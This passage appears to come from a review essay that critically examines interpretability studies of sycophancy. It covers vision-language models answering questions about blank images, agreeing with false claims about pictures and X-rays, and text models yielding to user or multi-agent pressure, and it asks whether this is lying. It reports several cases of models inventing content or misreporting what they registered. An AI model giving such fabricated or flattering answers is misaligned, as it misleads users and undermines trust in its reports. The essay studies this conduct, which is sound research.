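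Hong and Quan also narrowed what they infer from their probes. A probe on the hidden states can distinguish black-image runs from photograph runs with at least 99% accuracy, and the same kind of probe does no better than chance when the labels are random, so the result is real. But a black rectangle differs from a photograph in almost every respect, so we would expect the hidden states to differ too. Hong and Quan now say the probes show that models register the blank image. They no longer say the probes show that models preserve the evidence relevant to the question and ignore it, a claim that black images can't support because they contain no such evidence.

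The LAD score is more interesting than the probe because it concerns something the model might say. A score of 1.5 means that the black image made each token about 4.5 times as probable on average, which makes a six-token sentence about 8,000 times as probable. But the sentence may have been so improbable to begin with that the model is still very unlikely to say it.

It is also unclear what the models infer from the black image. When Hong and Quan tested the sentences one at a time on three models, the black image made "The image is completely black" much more probable but hardly changed the probability of "I cannot determine the answer from this image". The probability of a stock sentence is a poor guide to whether a model has inferred that it cannot answer, because Qwen3-VL-8B shows the same pattern yet refuses to answer in 92.7% of pairs.

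Some of the 28.1% may not be false answers. If a model is given a black image and answers "No, there are no skis in the image", it is right, but the study's rules count this as committing to an answer. The same goes for questions a model can answer from general knowledge. Other responses are clearly made up. One model said some fruit had probably come from a grocery store and cited a grocery bag as evidence, though the image was black.

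People reading such responses would usually miss the problem. Two annotators coded 150 responses without seeing the scores. They agreed on their codes for 25 of the visual sycophancy cases, and in 20 of those the model answered directly, with no sign that anything was wrong with the image.

The models differ greatly, and some also react very differently to different kinds of blank image. The table compares black images with random noise for six of the nine models. "Answered" means that the model registered the blank, changed its probabilities and still gave an answer.

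| Model | Black: answered | Black: refused | Noise: answered | Noise: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 71.8% | 8.1% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.1% | 55.2% | 6.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 34.3% | 44.5% | 47.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.5% | 46.9% | 46.2% | 24.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 4.3% | 66.0% | 7.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.9% | 98.0% | 0.2% | 94.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered almost six times as often when the blank image was black as when it was noise, while a smaller model in the same family answered more often when it was noise. A general willingness to say things it disbelieves would not explain why a model's answer rate depends so much on the kind of blank. It seems more likely that each model has learned only unevenly which kinds of input call for a refusal.

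A model that describes a road sign in a black image might have represented a road sign. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about pictures they never received. They hypothesize that some of these answers come from the wording of the question alone and others from "spurious images", meaning false visual content in the hidden states. If spurious images exist, some of these models are sincerely wrong. The researchers' probes could often tell responses that seemed to ignore the picture from responses that seemed to need it, but they did not test whether the states they found cause the answers.

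Hong and Quan show that models can register that an image is blank and still answer as if it weren't. This doesn't show that the models hold a belief their answers contradict, because nobody has tested whether the "blank" signal does anything in the model that a belief would do.

### The blue banana

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues showed ten models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, 493 pictures of objects with altered colours and asked what colour each object was. The correct answer is visible in the picture. The prompt doesn't say that a recoloured banana is yellow, so the pull towards that wrong answer comes from what the model has learned about bananas.

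Their main finding is that the hidden states encode the colour just as clearly when the model gets it wrong. They trained linear probes to read the colour and scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. The probes already scored above 0.86 on every model a tenth of the way through the layers. The probes' average confidence in the true colour differed by less than 0.03 between runs that ended in "blue" and runs that ended in "yellow".

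They also measured the distance between the hidden states for the blue banana and those for an ordinary yellow one. If poor perception caused the wrong answers, this distance should be smaller in the wrong runs. The ratio of the distances in right and wrong runs was close to 1, ranging from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models, and in some models the distance was slightly larger in the wrong runs.

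Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore describe the errors as failures of "arbitration". They used the logit lens to track the two colours through the layers and found that, on average, the true colour overtook the expected one between 36% and 71% of the way through. In the failures, the expected colour was ahead at the final layer. They also report that the size of the final lead predicts how often a model succeeds (a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models), whereas the strength of the colour information does not (0.198). The first correlation is nearly circular, because they define success as the true colour being ahead at the final layer.

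They then used activation patching to test whether the colour information affects the answer. They ran each model on the yellow banana, saved its hidden states at one layer, and inserted them into the run on the blue banana. In nine models, with 100 pictures each, the results depended heavily on which positions they overwrote:

| Positions overwritten | Answers that changed from the true colour to the expected one |
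|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 60% to 84% |
| Image positions only | 51% to 84% |
| Text positions only | 0% to 2% |
| Last position only | 0% to 1% |

The patch turned right answers into wrong ones, which is good evidence that the answer depends on what the image positions contain. But the result shows less than it seems to, because overwriting all of those positions with states from a yellow banana is close to swapping the picture. It shows that a model that said "blue" had relied on the picture, but it doesn't explain why other runs said "yellow" with the same information available.

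Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that no patch changed an answer from "yellow" to "blue" in 900 attempts. They take this to confirm that the influence runs in one direction. But the inserted states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so there was no reason for any of them to produce "blue".

Steering tests more directly whether a failing model could have used the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed the average difference between hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures and added it to the hidden states at every position. They also tried a finer-grained version that adjusts many separate features. On 293 new pictures, the best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The largest gain for InternVL2-8B came from correcting 14 answers and spoiling 3. Steering worked best in the early layers and did almost nothing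 at the layer where the true colour usually takes the lead.

When a model says that a blue banana is yellow, being able to read "blue" from its hidden states is not enough to show that it believes the banana is blue. A person who glances at a blue banana and says "yellow" out of habit has been careless, but we wouldn't accuse them of lying, even though their eyes took in the blue.

The results fit an unresolved conflict better, because small changes in wording sometimes changed the answer. InternVL2-26B gave the true colour for more than 76% of the pictures under most wordings, but for only 55% to 57% when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe". Three smaller models were steadier, giving the same colour under all eight wordings for 81.7% of the pictures, but the wording still affected the answer for nearly a fifth.

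The patching result doesn't apply directly to the kitchen example. Mentioning a dog leaves the states at the kitchen's image positions unchanged, so swapping them would have no effect. The false premise has to act at the text positions, which had little effect in the banana example.

### A right answer in the middle layers

Zhang's study uses questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks things like "Is there a chair in the image?", in the version where the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Some of the errors are "yes" answers about an absent object that would fit the scene. For each of three models, Zhang took 200 wrong answers and applied the logit lens at the end of the question. The right answer scored above the wrong one in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of the errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% for InternVL3-8B.

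"At least one layer" is a lenient standard. For InternVL3, Zhang scanned layers 6 to 26, and with only two plausible answers, the leading answer has many chances to change. Zhang doesn't report how often the *wrong* answer leads in some middle layer when the model ends up right, which would help in judging the result.

The result depends even more on the direction of the error. Zhang reports that the right answer led in a middle layer in 95% to 100% of cases where a model wrongly said "no" about an object that was present, but in under 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes" about an object that was absent. If so, the headline figures provide almost no evidence about models that register an object's absence but still say it is there.

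The middle layers would produce this split if they leaned towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. They would then contain the right answer in nearly every wrong "no" and in hardly any wrong "yes", without having detected anything. One of Zhang's experiments supports this explanation, because adding LLaVA's layer-12 prediction to its final prediction seems to have pushed answers towards "yes" in general. It corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers where a middle layer had favoured "yes" and six of the seven where no middle layer had, but it corrected none of 51 wrong "yes" answers.

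The figure of under 5% is doubtful, because other counts in the same paper fit it only for LLaVA, where a middle layer favoured "no" in about 1 in 52 wrong "yes" answers. Qwen2.5-VL gave 42 wrong "yes" answers, and a middle layer favoured "no" in 18 of them by one count and 24 by another. For InternVL3, the counts are 16 of 116 and 56 of 111. The counts for each model differ because Zhang's experiments scanned different ranges of layers. For these two models, the share of errors like the kitchen one in which a middle layer favoured the right answer could be anything from a seventh to a little over half.

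Zhang next used activation patching to test whether the middle-layer signal influences the answer. Zhang patched the start of the sequence, the last image position and the last text position, one at a time. Patching corrected no answers in 50 pairs of runs for LLaVA or 44 for Qwen2.5-VL, and at most 1 in 50 for InternVL3 at any one layer and position. Zhang concludes that the signal is "not causally active".

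The one exception involved an attention head, a component that lets one position take in information from others. Overwriting a single head in layer 20 of InternVL3 corrected 26% of the answers in one sample and 32% in another. But inserting random numbers of the same overall size corrected 14%, and inserting zeros corrected 10%, so some of the effect may have come from disturbing the model rather than from what the inserted states contained.

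The banana experiment gives a reason to distrust the null result. In that experiment, too, overwriting only the last position changed almost no answers, although overwriting the whole sequence changed most of them. Information about a picture is spread over many positions, so if researchers overwrite only one in a middle layer, later layers can recover the information from the others.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows at which layers the last position starts to matter. The study used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. The researchers inserted the last position's state from the edited run into the ordinary run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the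 new count. It barely moved in the first 20 or so of the 36 layers. At layer 27 the shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223, and by the final layer it was 0.301. Inserting the state at the final layer reproduces the edited run's output, so 0.301 is the whole effect of the extra leg, and about three quarters of that effect was present by layer 27. Zhang's window for the related model Qwen2.5-VL-7B ends at about the same relative depth, so a test there could easily miss information that reaches the last position later.

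Zhang's design also has a more basic problem. Suppose a model wrongly says "yes" when asked whether an image contains a chair. Zhang requires the inserted states to come from a run where the right answer was different and the model gave it. On a yes-or-no question, that means a run in which the model correctly said "yes". The test counts as a success only if the model switches to "no", but states from a "yes" run should push it towards "yes", which it was already saying.

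Zhang adopted the rule to stop the inserted states from imposing their own answer on the run. With only two possible answers, though, the rule also prevents a working signal from having a visible effect, so the test would probably come out null whether or not the model uses its middle-layer signal. A better version would insert states from a correct "no" run and compare their effect with that of states from unrelated "no" runs, to separate information about the chair from a general push towards "no".

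### X-rays with the wrong report

Only Eldagla and colleagues give their models a false statement about the picture. They study a medical system that retrieves a written report and shows it to a model with a chest X-ray. In 257 cases the X-ray was normal and the report described an abnormality, which is the medical counterpart of the absent dog. In 481 cases the X-ray was abnormal and the report was normal. Another 234 cases paired an abnormal X-ray with the most similar normal report. The model had to say whether the X-ray supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

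None of the four models ever answered "contradicts". Qwen2-VL answered "supports" at least 99% of the time in every condition. InternVL2-8B answered "supports" in 79.0% of the cases with an invented abnormality and "inconclusive" in 14.8%. In the other cases, it answered "supports" at least 97% of the time. The smaller LLaVA model failed to give a usable verdict 61% to 79% of the time, and the larger one 26% to 51% of the time, so it means less that they never answered "contradicts".

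The models may have detected the mismatch but not reported it, which could be concealment, or they may never have detected it. Eldagla and colleagues ran several tests to distinguish between these possibilities.

Eldagla and colleagues first trained a probe to separate matched from mismatched pairs using the hidden state at the last position. It reached an AUC of between 0.638 and 0.654, depending on the model. BiomedCLIP, a simpler model that scores how well a medical image and a text fit together, reached 0.531 in one comparison and 0.595 in another. The researchers conclude that the models carry some information about the mismatch, but acknowledge that the margin is small.

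Even this may be too generous, because a probe could get the same score without any information about the X-ray. There were 738 matched pairs, which is exactly 257 plus 481, so the matched set seems to consist of the same X-rays with their true reports. In that case 481 of the 738 mismatched reports were normal, but only 257 of the 738 matched ones were. A probe that only detected whether the report was normal, and guessed "mismatched" if it was, would have an AUC of

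$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{481}{738} - \frac{257}{738}\right) \approx 0.652.$$

The probes achieved almost exactly that. Eldagla and colleagues list a text-only test as future work, and until someone runs it, the probe scores are not evidence that the models detected anything wrong.

The other tests used InternVL2-8B. Eldagla and colleagues first steered it, at increasing strengths, along the average difference between mismatched and matched pairs. The rate of "contradicts" stayed at 0%. At the highest strength, "supports" had fallen from 89.8% to 83.1%, and "inconclusive" had risen from 8.5% to 16.9%. When they then removed the "inconclusive" option, InternVL2 answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports, 1.3% of the matched pairs, and none of the other mismatches. They also found that the model's attention to the image was slightly lower when the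 report was wrong, though this is only a correlation.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models were uncertain and were not hiding a contradiction they had detected. The evidence counts against the idea that a model has the answer "contradicts" ready and needs only a small push to give it. It is weaker evidence against lying in general, because strengthening a liar's belief that there is no dog does not make the liar admit it, and a liar who can no longer say "inconclusive" will say "supports" instead. The steering direction was also crude, as the researchers acknowledge, and if the probe picked up on normal reports, the direction probably did too.

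The evidence for uncertainty isn't strong either. Qwen2-VL hardly ever hedged, and the spread of InternVL2's output probabilities, which should be wider when a model is unsure, did not distinguish mismatched pairs from matched ones. Steering might also have made InternVL2 more hesitant about matched pairs, but Eldagla and colleagues report only that steering produced no contradictions for those pairs.

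They also acknowledge that they never checked whether the models could do the task. If InternVL2 can't tell a normal chest X-ray from an abnormal one without a report, it had nothing to conceal and no conflict to be uncertain about. The same tests would be easier to interpret on photographs of kitchens with a false note about a dog, using only pictures for which the model correctly says there is no dog without the note.

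## Whether agreeing and lying share a mechanism in text-only models

None of the image studies compares a model agreeing with a false claim to a model lying. Researchers have made that comparison with text-only models, where they can easily get a lie by asking for one. If agreeing with a mistaken user depends on the same parts of the model as lying on instruction, that is some reason to call the agreement dishonest.

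The most direct comparison, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, April 2026), contrasts two explanations of sycophancy. In the first, "blind agreement", the model has learned to please users and doesn't distinguish their correct beliefs from their mistakes. In the second, the model registers the mistake, but later components produce agreement anyway. Pandey concludes that the second is right.

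### Ranking attention heads by task

Pandey studied the attention heads of twelve open models from five companies. The models have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 208 to 5,120 heads each.

Pandey wrote two contrasting sets of prompts for each of three tasks:

- **Sycophancy.** The user says what they believe the answer to a trivia question is and asks, "Am I correct?" The user's answer is wrong in one set and right in the other.
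- **Judging statements.** The prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. The statement is false in one set and true in the other.
- **Instructed lying.** The prompt calls the model a dishonest assistant and tells it to assert a wrong answer, or calls it an honest assistant and asks for the truth.

The importance of head $h$ for a task is the size of the difference between its average outputs on the two sets:

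$$w_h = \lVert \bar{o}_h^{\,+} - \bar{o}_h^{\,-} \rVert.$$

Here $\bar{o}_h^{\,+}$ is the average vector that the head adds at the last position of the prompts in the first set, and $\bar{o}_h^{\,-}$ is the average for the second. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey lists the top $\sqrt{N}$ (rounded up) for each task. Two random lists of that length would share about one head.

Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list contains 15. The lists for sycophancy and for judging statements share 13 heads. Across the twelve models, these two lists share between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. The overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying is mostly lower, ranging from 25% to 74% in the seven models that Pandey tested on both.

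| Model | Top sycophancy heads shared with judging statements | Top sycophancy heads shared with instructed lying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 74% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 40% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 36% |

This ranking measures how much a head's output changes, which may not reflect how much the change affects the answer. Pandey also ranked the heads of three small models by patching one head at a time. In this second ranking, the top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for judging statements had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

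To test whether the shared heads affect behaviour, Pandey set the output of all 13 to zero in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. In larger models, Pandey removed the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. Gemma-2-27B's agreement rate rose from 10.5% to 100%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose by 27 percentage points.

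These results are better than any reported for a "no dog" signal. They show that some signal related to the user's error influences whether the model agrees, so at least in these models the agreement isn't pure indifference.

### Detecting an error and lying about it

Pandey's title goes further than this evidence supports. Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, and explicitly makes no claim about intent. The 40% to 87% figure comes from the statement-judging task, which doesn't require the model to lie, since answering "false" to a false statement is honest.

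The two tasks are also nearly the same. "I believe the capital of Australia is Sydney. Am I correct?" and "True or false: the capital of Australia is Sydney" both require the model to check a claim, so we should expect it to use many of the same heads for both. The shared heads may only detect the error, whether the model then corrects it or goes along with it, and play no part in deceit.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker for instructed lying, which is the fairer comparison. In Gemma-2-2B, the sycophancy list shares 6 of its 15 heads with instructed lying, but it shares 5 with a question-answering task that involves no judgement of correctness and that Pandey designed as a control. The lying prompts are also worded differently from the honest ones, so some of the heads may respond to words like "dishonest" and "lie".

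Pandey has a stronger argument based on the connections between heads. Altering individual connections had closely matching effects on sycophancy, judging statements and instructed lying, with correlations above 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4. This suggests that the shared parts work similarly in all three tasks. But if those parts detect errors, they would also work that way in a model that never deceived anyone. To find shared deceit, researchers would have to look for components that matter when a model agrees with a false claim and when it lies, but not when it honestly calls a statement false. Even those components might be hard to interpret, because a person who asks for a lie expects it, so telling it is a little like acting.

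Qwen3-8B has the highest overlap with instructed lying, at 74%. It agreed with every wrong opinion in Pandey's test and judged statements with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Silencing its shared heads reduced its agreement by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. These results make it hard to argue that the model detects the user's error.

The silencing experiment also provides little evidence about the cases that matter most for honesty, those in which the model didn't correct the user. Gemma-2-2B corrected the user 72% of the time, and the experiment shows that the shared heads helped it do so. In the other 28% of cases, the error signal may have been present but outweighed, or it may never have appeared. Pandey's ranking averages over all the prompts, regardless of how the model answered.

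Pandey applied the logit lens to wrong-opinion prompts and measured the gap between runs that ended in a correction and runs that ended in agreement. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap peaked at layer 19 of 26 and had shrunk by more than half by the last layer. Pandey takes this as a sign that the model settled on the right answer and then overrode it. But the wide gap in the middle layers suggests that the two kinds of run already differed by then. If the agreeing runs had also favoured the right answer at that stage, the gap should have been small. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew until the last layer, which Pandey interprets as no distinct override. Testing for an override would require plotting the agreeing runs separately, because a gap between two averages can't show whether those runs ever favoured the right answer.

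Gemma also judged statements just as well without heads that rank so high for that task, which is puzzling. Other heads may do the same job, or the shared heads may do less to detect an error than to turn a detected error into a "no". Pandey found that one end of the shared direction in Gemma favours words like "none" and "nothing", while the other favours "yes" and "agreed". Such a direction could represent that a statement is false or a readiness to reject it.

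Pandey's results best fit the unresolved conflict, one of the five descriptions of the kitchen answer. An error signal pushes Gemma towards correcting the user, something else pushes it towards agreeing, and either can determine its answer.

### Answers that a truth probe does not flag

If a model disbelieves its answer when it agrees with a user, a probe that recognises falsehoods in general should flag the answer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others.

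They then asked the model science and mathematics questions, first on their own and then with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and believed a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie. They used cases where it kept its original answer as controls. The truth probes were barely better than chance at telling the two apart, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together, including these cases, did well.

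Ying and colleagues infer that the model represents its sycophancy, but differently from other falsehoods. However, calling a sycophantic answer a "lie" assumes that the model still represents it as false, which needs to be shown. After a prompt from someone with a PhD in mathematics, the model may represent the new answer as true, in which case a truth probe shouldn't flag it. *BASIL* (2025) points out that prompts meant to induce sycophancy can contain valid evidence, so a changed answer may be a rational update. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty.

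Pandey reports much better transfer between sycophancy and falsehood, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, and attributes the difference to how the two studies built their probes. What the probes measure may matter more. Pandey's probe is trained to detect whether the *user* is wrong, using the hidden state before the model answers. Ying and colleagues' probes read the model's own answer to detect whether the *model* has switched. A model could initially represent the user's claim as wrong and then come to accept it. Ying and colleagues' measurement is therefore closer to a test of honesty, and its result fits a change of mind at least as well as a lie.

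### Is there a right answer to override?

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment when a model abandons a right answer it has already reached, as the word "overridden" implies it does. They gave seven models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions preceded by a remark like "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong, and the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average.

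Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track how strongly each layer of Llama-3.1-8B favoured the right answer and the user's answer. The model favoured neither in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, it came to favour the right answer if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer if they had. Wang and colleagues call this a late override of learned knowledge. But they also observe that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", so the opinion seems to have stopped the right answer from emerging at all, rather than overriding it.

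They also patched hidden states from runs without an opinion into runs with one, which reduced agreement, and the reverse swap induced it. But for Llama, they patched the last of its 32 layers, so the swap nearly replaced the answer itself.

Another of their tests bears on whether the user had persuaded the model. Some users introduced themselves as beginners and others as experts, such as professors. If the model treated the user's opinion as evidence, an expert's opinion should have carried more weight, but the rates differed by no more than 4.4% for any model. This fits indifference to truth better than reasoned persuasion, but it doesn't rule out persuasion, because a gullible listener may sincerely believe a beginner.

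In September 2026, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined the same Llama model and two others more closely. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own and incorrectly after hearing the user's opinion. They compared three versions of each question:

1. A plain version with no opinion.
2. A version in which the user names a wrong answer.
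3. A version with no opinion but with the letters of the right option and a wrong option exchanged, so that a different letter is now correct.

They took the hidden state at the last position of the plain run and inserted it into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. To measure how far this restored the plain run's answer, they computed

$$R_l = \frac{d_l - d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{plain}} - d_{\text{other}}}.$$

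In each run, $d$ is the score of the letter chosen in the plain run minus the score of the letter chosen in the other run before patching. Its value is $d_{\text{plain}}$ in the plain run, $d_{\text{other}}$ in the other run before patching, and $d_l$ in the other run after patching at layer $l$. The patch's effect is scaled so that 0 means it did nothing ($d_l = d_{\text{other}}$) and 1 means it fully restored the original answer ($d_l = d_{\text{plain}}$).

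When only the letters had changed, patching had almost no effect until layer 17, where the effect jumped because the answer reaches the last position there. When the user had given an opinion, patching had an effect from about layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before any answer does, and it biases which answer the model retrieves.

Chen and colleagues traced the user's opinion to a set of early attention heads. Probes could easily read the user's answer from these heads, but not the correct answer. In Llama, silencing a few of the heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. The same heads mattered when the user described the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, so they weren't just copying a word.

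Silencing these heads makes a model agree less, whereas silencing Pandey's heads made Gemma-2-2B agree more. The two findings are compatible because a model could have both kinds of head. In Pandey's sycophancy prompts, the user always gives an opinion, so heads that only carry an opinion would respond similarly to both sets of prompts and rank low. Chen and colleagues compare prompts with and without an opinion, which makes those heads easier to detect. They suggest that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness instead.

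If the opinion comes first, there may be no finished answer to override. The opinion would instead shape the answer as it forms, and the model would give that answer sincerely. This is closest to a change of mind, except that the model had not yet settled on an answer in that run. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Chen and colleagues patched only the last position. When a model answers correctly, it takes the answer from the positions of the right option, and those positions could still mark that option as correct in the runs where the model follows the user.

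### Pressure from several agents

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) put a model under much heavier pressure in *Not Just RLHF*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently on its own. They then showed it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by a statement that all three agreed. Depending on the condition, the arguments appeared as quotes from the user, as Llama's own earlier replies, or as output from a tool. A separate condition had no other models, only a user who insisted on the wrong answer and said they had no patience for incorrect ones.

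Before applying any pressure, they trained a probe to read the correct letter from the model's last layer, then froze it. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time. If pressure only made the model's answer less distinct, the probe's accuracy should fall towards 25%. If pressure replaced the answer, accuracy should fall below 25%, because the probe would keep finding the wrong letter. The middle column below counts the questions on which the hidden state at layer 25 had moved closer to the wrong answer's typical state than to the right answer's.

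| Source of pressure | Moved to the wrong answer | Probe finds the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One insistent user | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three models, quoted by the user | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| Three models, shown as Llama's own replies | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| Three models, shown as tool output | 98.0% | 0.75% |

Kumarappan and Mujoo call the results below 25% "substitution". These results are good evidence that the model's *answer* was replaced, but not that its belief was. The probe reads the last layer just before the model produces a letter, when a model lying by answering "A" would also be preparing to output "A".

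Two other experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo are more informative. In the first, they reset the features that had changed most under pressure to their normal values at layer 19. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 points, but the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5. In the second, they subtracted the average effect of pressure at layer 25, which lowered the wrong answer by 32.5 points and raised the right one by 10.5. In both cases, most of the lost probability went to the other two wrong answers. If the model had still represented the right answer intact while giving the false one, weakening the false answer should have raised the right one more. This favours a change of mind over a lie, though the interventions were crude and may not have removed all the effects of pressure.

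The model also seemed to give the arguments some weight, at least when the user quoted them. Replacing persuasive arguments with nearly nonsensical ones lowered the rate from 75.75% to 30.25%, and a single dissenting model that argued for the right answer lowered it to 5.25%. But when the nearly nonsensical arguments came as tool output, the rate was 99.75%. Adopting almost any answer from a tool, however bad the reasoning, looks like indifference to whether the answer is true.

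The insistent-user condition is the closest match to the kitchen example, and in it the probe averaged 35.5%, somewhat above chance. This average doesn't show that the model half believed the right answer, because it can come from some runs in which the model held firm and others in which it switched completely. The condition therefore provides no evidence of replacement and little evidence against it.

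Models that had not been fine-tuned gave way at least as often as their fine-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons, so training to please human raters can't fully explain why models give way.

### Several behaviours under one name

Sycophancy may not have a single mechanism. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished between agreeing with a false claim (such as a user's statement that 18 − 12 = 5), agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, and computed a direction in the hidden states for each behaviour.

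In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07. Steering along one direction changed the matching behaviour and mostly didn't affect the others. So the model can represent the two kinds of agreement differently, even though it answers "yes" in both cases.

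This seems to support the idea that the model knows when it is agreeing with something false, which would meet one condition for lying. But without steering, the model almost never agreed with the false claims, so the examples of false agreement were presumably written for it. Vennemeyer and colleagues also read the hidden state at the end of a sentence, after the answer has been given. A model that can subtract may well register the mistake after reading "18 − 12 = 5", but that doesn't show that it registers the mistake while producing such an answer itself. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to deception.

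*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on both sides of each topic. When told to act as a friend in casual conversation, the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On seven topics like this, it agreed with both sides 93% of the time on average, compared with 5% under a neutral prompt. The model probably had no settled preference to misreport, so this agreement is closer to indifference, or to playing an easy-going friend, than to lying. On well-established facts, it agreed with the false side less than 6% of the time, even when told to act as a friend.

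The two kinds of agreement occupied different regions of the hidden states, as in Qwen3-30B, but steering against agreement reduced both, cutting sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with true facts by 14%. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to read a distinction in a model's hidden states without being able to control it.

Agreement with false factual claims may need to be divided into subtypes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) noted in July that no earlier study had tried to do this. The September study by Chen and colleagues suggests a likely division, based on whether the user proposes another answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just 4 of the 10 most important early heads were the same as when the user proposed one. Several of the other six encoded the model's original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it.

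Of the findings in these studies, that one comes closest to a lie, because the model may still hold the right answer while moving away from it. However, the model had given its original answer earlier in the conversation, so an attention head could be reading that answer from the text even if the model no longer treats it as true.

### Repeating the tests with pictures

A text-only model answers trivia questions from what it learned in training, whereas a vision-language model has to use the photograph to tell what is in the kitchen. Researchers would first need to show that an error signal like Pandey's exists for absent objects. Pictures allow a cleaner test than text does. Pandey had to change the words of a trivia claim to make it false, but "There is a dog by the fridge. Am I correct?" can be paired with two photographs that differ only in whether the dog is there. Any head that responds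 differently to the two must be responding to something in the picture. Researchers could also check whether these are the same heads that detect false statements in text.

They would then have to find the signal when the model is asked the loaded question, "What colour is the dog by the fridge?", which doesn't invite it to check as "Am I correct?" does. If the signal appeared only with "Am I correct?", the model would be able to detect the error but would not have done so when it answered "Brown", which would be carelessness or indifference.

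If the signal did appear, the next step would be to compare the runs in which the model agreed with three other kinds of run: those in which it sincerely mistook a bag for a dog, those in which it correctly denied that there was a dog, and those in which it said there was a dog because the prompt told it to lie. If the agreement resembled the instructed lies more than the sincere mistakes, that would be evidence of dishonesty. The resemblance would have to go beyond the error signal, however, because that signal should also appear in the honest denials.

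Timing also matters. In the study that added a third leg to pictures of ostriches, the extra leg had little effect on the last position until more than halfway through the model's layers. A dog mentioned in the user's text might affect that position sooner. Researchers could adapt the patching method of Chen and colleagues to find the layers at which the user's claim and the picture each start to affect the answer. If the claim affects it first, the model may never form the belief that the kitchen has no dog in it, and answering "Brown" would then not contradict anything it believed.

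## Written reasoning and misreporting when it pays

Many vision-language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read that text without probes or patching. Sometimes the reasoning contradicts the answer, as when Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that a picture contained no licence plate and then gave a position for one.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied what happens to this reasoning when a user asserts a wrong answer. They tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2 Reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini, Mistral Small 4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs from a benchmark on racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly without pressure, then added one sentence naming a wrong answer. The sentence either stated the answer outright ("The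 answer is ...") or presented it as a belief, a strong conviction, an expert's opinion or something everyone agreed on. It came either right after the question in the same message or as the user's reply once the model had answered.

Two language models judged whether the reasoning had given way to the user's claim, and a third broke ties. When it had, a judge sorted its sentences into five categories and picked out the category in which the reasoning first moved towards the user's answer:

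- reading the image, where the model now describes the picture differently
- reasoning and derivation, where the description stays accurate but an inference bends towards the wrong answer
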